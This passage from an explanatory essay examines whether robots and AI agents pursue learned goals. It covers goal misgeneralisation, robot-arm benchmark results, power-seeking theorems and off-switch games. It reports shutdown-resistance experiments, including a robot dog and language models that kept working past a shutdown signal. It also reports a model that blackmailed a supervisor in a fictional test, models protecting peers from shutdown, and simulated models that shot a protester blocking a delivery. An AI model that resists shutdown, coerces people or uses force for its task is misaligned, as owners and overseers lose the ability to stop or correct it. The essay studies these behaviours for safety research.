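Critics object that Turner's argument covers only some kinds of learning. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay is about *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a controller directly without building a model of the world for it to plan with. A forum post titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The chess and Go program AlphaZero, for instance, searches ahead for moves that lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. Critics also cite language models that exploit loopholes in their scoring as a sign that those models aim at the score. Turner's defenders can answer that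 training would have strengthened any exploit that raised the score, whether or not the model had a concept of a score.

The end-wall experiment in CoinRun bears on this dispute because the program learned by a method that Turner's note names. The program has an *actor*, which picks the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the program was touching the end wall, and whether or not a coin was there made no noticeable difference. If the program had been pursuing reward under a false belief about where the reward was, it should have stopped at the wall. It ran straight through, away from the place where the critic's estimate was highest. So this program did not aim at reward, or even at its own mistaken estimate of reward. A robot that planned its route using the critic's estimates would have behaved differently, and the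 objections to Turner's essay are right about robots of that kind.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Everyone agrees that the learning algorithm searches for controllers that earn a lot of reward, but they disagree about what the controller does once the algorithm has produced it. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* separates the states an agent steers towards from the measure that scores its success. The charger robot steers towards a place on the floor, and its success is scored in points. After its sale, a robot still uses both only if it keeps learning, in which case its owners could change where it goes by changing what they reward.

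### A stored movement instead of a goal

A robot that keeps going to the same place may have learned only a route or a movement, rather than a goal. A robot with the goal of reaching the door finds it from anywhere in the room, whereas one that has learned a route gets there only if it starts in the usual place.

Langosco and colleagues showed that a calculation can sometimes distinguish pursuing a goal from following fixed reactions. They compared how well two explanations predicted a path through a grid of 20 by 20 squares: that the path headed for a particular square, or that it followed fixed reactions to whatever lay directly ahead. The calculated probability of a goal was above 99.9 per cent for paths that led from random starting points to the target's old position, and about 7 per cent for paths that imitated a memorised route from a different starting point. The researchers generated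 these paths with simple rules they wrote themselves, and they warn that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, which would make it hard to apply to a robot in a street.

The best evidence of stored movements comes from *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly by copying demonstrations. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. By 2025, many models scored above 90 per cent.

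In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects in the test scenes because the scenes were almost identical to those used in training. Of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and π0 fell to a success rate of zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement. A robot on wheels that repeated a learned movement toward a doorway would look as if it wanted to get out, though few people would say that the arm wanted the empty spot on the table.

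*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and also changed the arm's starting position. With the new starting positions, the success rate of π0 fell from 94 to 7 per cent, and that of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97 to 37 per cent. A stored movement would fail in this way, because it leads to the right place only from the right start. Extra objects on the table made little difference to several of the models, but moving the target made a large difference. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models still tended to go for the soup.

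Newer models do much better on these tests, which suggests that not every current robot replays its training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, about two percentage points above π0.5, though large rearrangements of the scene remain a problem.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models almost always went to the requested object's old place, while the sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The researchers then asked for a different object in an unchanged scene. Three models ignored the new request and went to the usual place for that scene. The others mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood during its own training. These models had linked the object's name to a place,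 so a charger robot of this type would respond to the word "charger" by driving to the door.

The researchers found signs of both goals inside π0.5. They measured *attention*, the weight that a network gives to each part of its input. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention linking its name to its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent, yet the arm still mostly went to the old place. They then blocked parts of the network and used a stricter count, by which the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route from the instruction through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts.

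This model had learned both to go to the object and to go to the place where the object had been in training. When the two differed, it usually went to the old place. Nobody could have seen this conflict in the arm's behaviour while the objects stayed in their training positions. In a larger test, strengthening the tendency to go to the object and suppressing the tendency to go to the old place, without further training, raised the rate of reaching moved objects from 22 to 53 per cent.

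### The evidence from physical robots

Almost all of this happened in simulation. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran one of the few related tests on a real arm, a UR10e controlled by π0.5. They recorded the network's internal activity while the arm did one task, such as putting a plush toy in a bowl, and played it back while the arm was supposed to be doing another, such as stacking blocks. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the playback. They then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, and its gripper closed on nothing if no other object was there.

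This shows that the recorded activity specified a place, not an object. But without the playback, the same arm went to the object in its new position. The experiment therefore does not show that a physical robot would, on its own, keep returning to a place it knew from training. In the team's simulations, π0.5 also carried out a task in 29 of 30 trials when told not to. If an owner told such a robot not to go to the door and it went anyway, the owner might think it defiant, although the word "not" had just had no effect on it.

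*LTM* (2026) describes a physical case that looks a little more like a wrong goal. A robot had to move one to four objects from one box to another. Without a memory, π0.5 moved the right number in 11 per cent of trials. It tended to keep moving objects until the first box held about as many as had been left over, on average, in the demonstrations. One could describe this as the goal of making the box look familiar, but the observation is informal, and a model with no record of what it has moved may have little besides the box's appearance to go by. With a memory added, the success rate rose to 83 per cent.

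Nobody appears to have shown that a physical robot learned a goal of leaving, or even to have published a demonstration of goal misgeneralisation on a physical robot that rules out a stored movement. Goal misgeneralisation does not require a simulator, and a real robot that always charged beside a door could develop it too. But Promobot's reported persistence, even if it happened, would fit a stored route at least as well as a learned goal. Telling the two apart would take experiments that move the door.

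## Would a robot resist confinement or shutdown in order to do its task?

The office robot that leaves its room to reach its dock in the corridor has exactly the goal its designers intended. Some researchers argue that this case is typical, since almost any task goes better if the machine keeps running and can move freely. They are largely right that this would help a machine, but it is less clear that real machines try to keep running or avoid confinement, and most of the evidence comes from language models without bodies.

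### Why staying on is useful

Even a robot that is indifferent to its own survival must avoid being destroyed if destruction would keep it from reaching its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote that paper, puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

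In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general version, which researchers call the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying switched on and acquiring resources are two examples. Freedom of movement is another, since most goals are harder to achieve in confinement.

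Not every goal gives a robot a reason to resist confinement or shutdown. A robot that guards a room from the inside doesn't need to leave it, and a robot whose job ends at six doesn't need to stay on after that.

### Counting the places where a robot could end up

Suppose a robot stands in a room with an open door and can choose one place to stay for good. Two of the eight possible places are in the room and six are outside. We know nothing about its reward function except that somebody drew the value of each place independently from the same continuous distribution. Each place is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best one is outside is:

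$$P(\text{best place is outside}) = \frac{6}{2+6} = 0.75$$

A robot that works out which place is best and goes there will leave confinement three times out of four because more of the places are outside, even though nobody rewarded leaving itself.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, without needing a random draw. If a reward function gives the eight places eight different values, those values can be arranged among the places in 8! = 40,320 ways. The highest value lands outside in 30,240 of them, so three arrangements send the robot out for each one that keeps it in. Turner and colleagues call such a family of rearrangements an *orbit*. They say an option is better for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative.

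The same reasoning applies to shutdown, because a robot that shuts down stays in one state for ever. If we add the off state to the eight places, it is the best option in only one case out of nine. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means death and the other directions keep thousands of outcomes open. If the rules stay the same, staying alive is still better under most scoring systems.

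They also define a state's *power* as roughly how well an agent could do starting from it, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward at each place is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ places is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. A patient robot that is off has only one state and averages 1/2. It averages 2/3 when shut in the room and 8/9 when the door is open.

All of this assumes a perfect planner that maximizes only its average reward over the very long run. A robot that gives more weight to near-term reward may settle for a mediocre place nearby. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and a robot that always knows which state it is in.

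The 75 per cent figure also depends on how finely an engineer divides the outside. If she divides it into 60 squares instead of six, the chance of leaving rises to 97 per cent, and if she treats it as one place, the chance falls to 33 per cent. For most tasks, two neighbouring squares of pavement are worth nearly the same, so treating their values as independent makes the outside look more attractive than it is.

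### Trained goals are not random draws

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some members of an orbit much more likely than others. Suppose good training makes each place in the room twenty times as likely to be the best as each place outside. The two indoor places then have a combined weight of 40, against 6 for the six places outside, so the robot leaves in about 13 per cent of cases.

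A robot may also value staying in, alongside whatever else it values. Suppose the eight values lie between 0 and 1 as before, but each place in the room gets an extra half point. The chance that the best place is outside is then:

$$\int_{0.5}^{1} 6y^5\,(y-0.5)^2\,dy \approx 0.14$$

Here $y$ is the value of the best outdoor place, and $6y^5$ is its probability density. The factor $(y-0.5)^2$ is the probability that both indoor places are worth less than $y$, even with their bonus. A preference for staying inside, worth half the range of the other values, reduces exits from 75 per cent to 14 per cent.

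Thorstad (2026) makes a philosophical version of this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Like Gallow, another critic of the thesis, he separates the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue those things, which Bostrom joined. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

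Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. A robot needs a much weaker motive to go through a door. It only has to value what it would gain outside more than staying in. If its designers gave it no reason to stay in, a slightly shorter route to a shelf is enough. So his objection is a reason to doubt that a robot would do anything to get out, but a robot could still leave because nothing in its goals counts against it.

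In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring training into the theory. Training rules out goals that would have led to poor performance in the situations the system met, but it may leave open what the system values elsewhere. Thorstad (2026) explains their argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose the system reaches a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to unfamiliar states. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the value of the off state with that of an unfamiliar state where the system could remain produces a new goal that fits the training equally well. Under the new goal, shutting down is a mistake if the system is patient enough. The more of these unfamiliar states there are, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutdown.

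Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals that fit the training are equally likely. He argues that a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even though the situation is new to them. Trained systems also learn general features and apply them to unfamiliar cases. This argument is convincing for a language model, which has trained on text about nearly everything, but less so for the charger robot from the previous section, which trained only in closed rooms and learned nothing about streets. Even that robot probably wouldn't pick a goal at random, judging by the agents that had stable preferences among unfamiliar shapes.

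The controller that training produces also differs from the best possible one. Turner has argued that trained systems don't aim at reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override, points out that this argument counts against applying his theorems to them. Turner extended the theory to learned policies in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He and Prasad Tadepalli showed that a broad class of decision-makers tends to move towards states with more options, if they can be redirected from one goal to another. A robot that accepts any destination as an input might belong to that class, but one that has memorised a single route would not.

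### What an off switch is worth

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the engineering task as building an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Some systems meet the first two conditions because they have no information about the button. Thornley's example is MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that can't interfere with its own shutdown, whatever its goal. Gaak was probably in the same position, since no report suggests that it could detect an off switch or predict the effect of using one.

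Thornley proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with their shutdown button, under conditions that look innocuous. Roughly, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer either that the button stay unpressed or that it be pressed. A patient agent will give up something now to influence the button later.

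The office robot has more reason to resist shutdown if it is patient, meaning that it gives more weight to future reward. It earns one point a minute for as long as it runs, which is worth 10 points at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 3.3 at 0.7. Suppose somebody is about to switch it off for good, and it would lose 5 points' worth of work by blocking the switch. Blocking would leave the patient robot (0.9) 5 points better off and the impatient one (0.7) about 1.7 points worse off. Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot impatient, because a robot that ignores the future is bad at long jobs.

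Thorstad replies that these theorems leave out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change what an agent prefers, either because the agent cares about obeying or because it learns something from the request. People seldom reach for an off switch without a reason, so a robot that sees someone reaching for its switch may have learned that its plan is bad.

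Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a small game. Imagine a robot that is considering whether to wash a carpet with a new detergent. It can go ahead without giving its owner a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce the plan and wait, so that the owner can either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot tries to do what is best for the owner, but it isn't sure what that is. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that washing the carpet is worth +10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If the owner always makes the right decision, the robot's options are worth:

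$$\text{go ahead: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Waiting is worth 4 points more because the owner stops the robot exactly when the detergent would ruin the carpet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational owner, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

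If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth $6-10q$ points. This is better than going ahead only if $q$ is below 40 per cent. If the robot is more confident, say 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9 points and waiting is worth $9.5-10q$, so it should ignore an owner who errs more than 5 per cent of the time. When a good plan gains as much as a bad plan loses, the robot should wait as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad.

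Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The owner allows an action worth $U$ with this probability:

$$\pi^{H}(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how error-prone the owner is. At $\beta = 5$, the owner misjudges an action worth 10 points about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 1 point about 45 per cent of the time. Some people should have no switch, and the paper's example is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car.

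The robot also has to treat the owner's decision as information. If it treats the decision as a random event, it has no reason to wait. If the owner switches it off 40 per cent of the time whatever the plan, waiting is worth only 60 per cent of 2 points, or 1.2. The warehouse robot that people carried in from the rain made the same mistake of treating people's decisions as random.

Later work supports the main result but shows how delicate it is. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain about its owner's wishes will defer so much that it is too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the owner communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what the owner values. When the owner is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it remains uncertain.

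The game assumes that the robot is trying to do what its owner values. A robot whose goal has misgeneralised doesn't fit this assumption. If the charger robot has learned to drive to the door, its owner's wishes don't affect where it drives, and seeing the owner reach for the switch gives it no reason to stop. Making it more uncertain about those wishes wouldn't help. The game therefore shows how a robot with a suitable goal could remain easy to switch off, but not how to train such a robot.

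Another approach is to make the robot indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the run longer. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently within each run length but chose between lengths almost at random. This removes one reason to resist shutdown, but Thorstad objects that it also removes a reason to finish worthwhile work. A cleaning robot trained this way might choose at random between a short run and a long one, even if it could clean ten times as many rooms in the long one.

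### The robot dog

The best-known physical test, which Palisade Research published in February 2026, used a robot dog. A language model saw the room through the dog's camera and sent the dog movement commands. Pressing a red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN" took effect at the dog's next action. The shutdown ran through software that the model could change. A switch that cut power to the motors would have given the model much less opportunity to interfere.

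The dog interfered in 52 of 100 simulated trials and 3 of 10 physical trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the observed count, runs from about 42 to 62 per cent for the simulated trials and from 7 to 65 per cent for the physical ones. The dog may be less likely to resist in the real room than in the simulated one, but ten physical trials are too few to tell.

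When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, it still interfered in 2 of 100 simulated trials, according to Palisade Research's announcement on X. The interval for that rate is 0.2 to 7 per cent, far below the range without the instruction. The Palisade Research summary of the technical report gives no figure for this condition, but it also says that the instruction reduced the behaviour in simulation without eliminating it. A small number of physical trials could easily miss behaviour this rare. If the true rate were 2 per cent, ten trials would show no interference about 82 per cent of the time.

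These intervals account only for chance, not for how the rate might change with a different room, model or wording. But the dog experiment is still better evidence than anything from Rotherham or Perm, because the researchers repeated the trial and changed one condition on purpose. It shows that a language model controlling a physical robot can act against its own shutdown, but not why, since shutdown would have left the patrol unfinished as well as ending the robot's activity.

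### Finishing the task or staying on

A larger study that used only language models comes closer to separating the two motives. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

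An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

ScienceAlert reports that 8 of the 13 models interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when they had no instruction about it, and 6 did when they were told to allow it. This count understates the instruction's effect, because a model that interferes once counts as much as one that interferes 900 times. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed shutdown unless the researchers told them to avoid it.

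Most of the models tested became more likely to resist when the instruction was moved to the system prompt, the part of the input where developers put standing rules. This was less expected, because models should give these rules more weight. Neither a drive to survive nor a determination to finish the maths explains this very well. The result suggests that some of the resistance depended on how the models processed their instructions.

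The Google DeepMind researchers who blamed ambiguous instructions used a similar set-up but a stricter measure. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so even looking around before shutting down was non-compliance. With no warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent. In the other 16 per cent, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress.

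The clarified instruction also explained that the model should comply by continuing to request problems. In some earlier failures, the model had stopped doing anything, apparently taking this to be the way to shut down. Gemini complied in every run with the new wording, so its underlying rate of resistance under those conditions was probably below 0.4 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs.

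Two further tests bear on the models' motive. In the first, the researchers waited until the models had handed in their answers before asking them to shut down. All three complied every time, even with the original, unclarified instructions. A model that valued staying on for its own sake should have resisted here too. In the second, the researchers kept the clear instructions but told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs.

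However, Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more often when the researchers told them that they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. A motive of self-preservation would explain this, but so would a motive to finish the task, since a permanent shutdown also rules out finishing it later. The DeepMind test with the threat of replacement doesn't settle the matter, because instructions clear enough to produce perfect compliance could hide a mild preference for survival.

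Many of the models may not have believed the threat. When Gemini failed to comply immediately, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle in 33 per cent of cases. After an advance warning there were fewer failures, but the share rose to 89 per cent. A model that treats the shutdown message as a puzzle isn't necessarily trying to survive or to finish its maths.

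One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that obedience doesn't show that the models lacked an instrumental reason to resist. They may have recognised that staying on would help but given more weight to the instruction. He argued that developers can only add instructions against unwanted behaviours they have thought of. One of the researchers replied that he thought ordinary instruction-following and a narrow form of instrumental convergence explained all the results. In the narrow form, a model blocks a particular shutdown because the shutdown would stop a particular task. He distinguished this from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might produce.

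The commenter answered that the narrow form was what had worried him all along. I think he is right that it counts as instrumental convergence, and that the researcher is right that these experiments give no good evidence for anything more. If a robot blocks its off switch to finish vacuuming, its owner has a problem even if the robot has no interest in survival. But the remedy is easier, since the owner can wait until the floor is clean or make it clear that the switch takes priority over the vacuuming.

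Other studies may show models resisting shutdown for reasons beyond their task. Rogelberg (2026) quotes researchers who describe "peer preservation", in which AI models protect other models from shutdown, as a measurable phenomenon across frontier models. A model's own task would explain this only if the task required the other model's help. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that such results show resistance in some situations, but doubts that they show much about situations where obeying matters most, because researchers have tested few tasks and most of the stubborn resistance in the maths study came from one model.

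### When a person blocks the way

None of these models had to get past a physical barrier. The closest test is a simulation in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), in which language models controlled a delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. At each step, the model received a picture from the robot's camera. In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the entrance to the warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and continued the delivery.

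The model shot a person who stood between the robot and its task, which seems to fit the instrumental argument. The interval for the underlying rate is about 51 to 85 per cent, so the result was not a fluke. But the need to deliver a package can't explain all the shooting. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, which had nothing to do with the delivery, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. GPT-5.6 also shot in a scene of this kind. At least some of the shooting therefore probably came from a readiness to use force on violent people.

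The other three models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone, although the entrance was blocked for them too and shooting the protester would have helped them make the delivery. This is Thorstad's point about the bank. We can't predict which models will take an action from its usefulness. The robot and the protester existed only in a simulation, so the models may have treated the scene as a game.

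### A robot that sounds afraid

Language models can also make a robot look as if it is resisting when it isn't. In 2025, the company Andon Labs ran Butter-Bench, which tested how well language models could control a robot vacuum cleaner that had to deliver butter. In one run, the robot failed to dock with its charger, and the model produced a stream of alarmed text. Tyson, in Tom's Hardware, presented this as a stressed-out robot having a meltdown.

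The robot failed to dock because of a mechanical or navigational problem, which ordinary robot vacuums have too. A vacuum without a language model would have flashed a light or stopped, and people wouldn't have read a state of mind into it. The model's text doesn't show that it was pursuing survival, because language models are trained on many stories in which machines fear being switched off and can write a similar one when the battery runs low. The episode would count as shutdown resistance only if the robot had done something that kept it running.

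In a comment on Tyson's article, a reader asked what 100 attempts would have produced, since a language model's output varies from run to run. Palisade ran its simulated robot dog 100 times and judged each run by whether the model interfered with the shutdown, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

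## How can one test whether a robot is pursuing a goal?

Repeating a trial can't show whether a robot is pursuing a goal if a robot without a goal would behave the same way in that trial. A hundred runs would only show how often the behavior occurs. Researchers have proposed three formal ways to tell the two kinds of robot apart. Each measures something different, so the same robot can pass one test and fail another.

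### Comparing a goal with a list of reactions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two descriptions predicts a system's movements better. A *device* description lists how the system reacts to each input. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best step towards it. An observer calculates how probable the recorded path would be under each kind of description, averaged over many possible lists and goals. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is:

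$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path}) = \frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{path}\mid\text{device})}$$

One experiment used a triangle that moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent description, the triangle's possible goals were the balloons. In the device description, the triangle followed a list of reactions that could depend only on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall it met, the device description was far more probable. A rule of turning right at each wall predicts the wall-turning path better than a goal of avoiding walls does, although someone watching might think the triangle had that goal. When the triangle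 moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92 per cent, although neither description predicted its movement well.

A system that only reacts can still count as an agent by this method. Orseau and his co-authors mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. A full list of its reactions would be enormous, whereas the description "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what it does. The same could be true of a robot's trained controller.

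### Changing what the robot's actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

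"Discovering Agents" illustrates the test with a mouse on ice, which can set off to the left or the right. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so setting off to the right gets the cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, of runs. If somebody changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, setting off to the left gives the better chance. A mouse that is after the cheese will start setting off to the left once it has had enough runs to learn about the change, but a mouse that only has a habit of going right will not.

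A second step tests whether the mouse seeks a position for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experimenters hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing, and then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Similarly, the owners of the office robot with its dock in the corridor could let it recharge anywhere and see whether it still adapts its route to reach the corridor.

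One could test a wheeled robot by swapping the cables to its two motors. The swap would turn Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle into his other vehicle, which always turns away from the light. A robot that kept learning could find out how to steer again.

This is a demanding test. If a room's heater were replaced with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. They say the same of most trained controllers, which stop adapting when training ends. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, and training in a changed world would have produced a different controller. Each system therefore counts as an agent if one includes the process that made it. The charger robot would fail this test by itself, even though it drives to the door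 in every house. Its owners still need to know whether it will leave, so they also need a weaker test.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. They take a candidate goal, written as a function $U$ that assigns a number to each outcome, and imagine policies that pursue it with every degree of skill but are otherwise as random as possible. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, measures how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's decisions than blind guessing does:

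$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D\mid \text{inputs})-\ln\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi'$ ranges over the imagined ones, and $n_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A robot that chooses among the four sides of a pen and heads for the open door seven times out of eight, with its errors spread evenly over the other three sides, scores 0.87 out of a possible 1.39.

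A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since that is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score is lower when the goal is easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a small grid world from one square to four, and the score of a perfect policy for reaching it fell because more policies would have reached it. For the same reason, leaving a pen with gaps on three sides is weak evidence that a robot aims to get out.

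One of their theorems shows that if a system's decisions affect the final outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for that state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A robot that can reach its dock only through the door may therefore look even more intent on the doorway than on the dock. Watching it for longer in the same room will not show whether leaving is its goal or only a means to reach the dock.

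A low score can also mean that the robot is bad at what it is trying to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance, and 1 means full use. For example, if a robot with a poor camera reaches the open door in 60 per cent of runs when its keepers order it to, and just as often without an order, it scores 1 for heading to the door.

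Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A robot that heads for a door may be trying to reach the door, the corridor or any place far from the charger. No score can rule out every possible goal but one, but experimenters can test particular candidates against each other by moving one and leaving the others where they are. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

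### Looking for the goal inside the network

The activity inside a robot's network may show where the robot was heading, even when its path does not. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They found plans in the network's internal activity and showed that changing these plans changed its behaviour. This is stronger evidence than finding the plans alone, because a network can contain information that it does not use.

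Such searches can miss part of a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes 11 internal channels that seemed to track cheese in a maze. Editing one channel could redirect the network towards other squares, and editing all 11 worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Similarly, an engineer who removed one door-tracking part from a robot might leave others in place.

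In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model navigate small grids. They trained a separate network to reconstruct each grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions showed roughly where the model and its target were, but blurred the walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for its target with an inaccurate map, although someone who saw only its path might have concluded that it had no goal. But the researchers could not reliably change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, so it is unclear how much the model relied on this map.

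This general approach failed in a study by Rajcic and Søgaard, who trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used a classifier to identify each network's task from the numbers inside it. The classifier did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted data points, and the classifier was given their fixed numbers instead of their activity during a task. The result is a reason not to expect the same goal to look the same in every network, though not a reason to give up on examining a particular robot.

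### An experiment with four doors

No keeper of a robot that got out is known to have run an experiment that could distinguish between the explanations, though doing so would not be difficult. The keepers could build a square pen with an identical door in the middle of each side, open one door, shine a lamp through it, and put the target of the robot's task, such as its dock, outside. They would then place the robot in the middle, facing a random direction, and record which side it reaches first.

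The random starting direction keeps a dragging wheel from taking the robot to the same side every time. Recording the first side the robot reaches distinguishes wall followers from robots pursuing a goal, because wall followers get out through any gap but first meet the fence at a random place. The keepers should also check that the robot can find the open door when ordered to. If it can't, its failure to go there is not evidence about its goals.

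They then make four changes, one at a time. The table gives the result each explanation predicts, where "no change" means the robot does what it did before.

| Explanation | Open a different door and shine the lamp through it | Move only the lamp to another side | Put the task's target inside | Block the doorway with a clear panel, leaving a longer way out |
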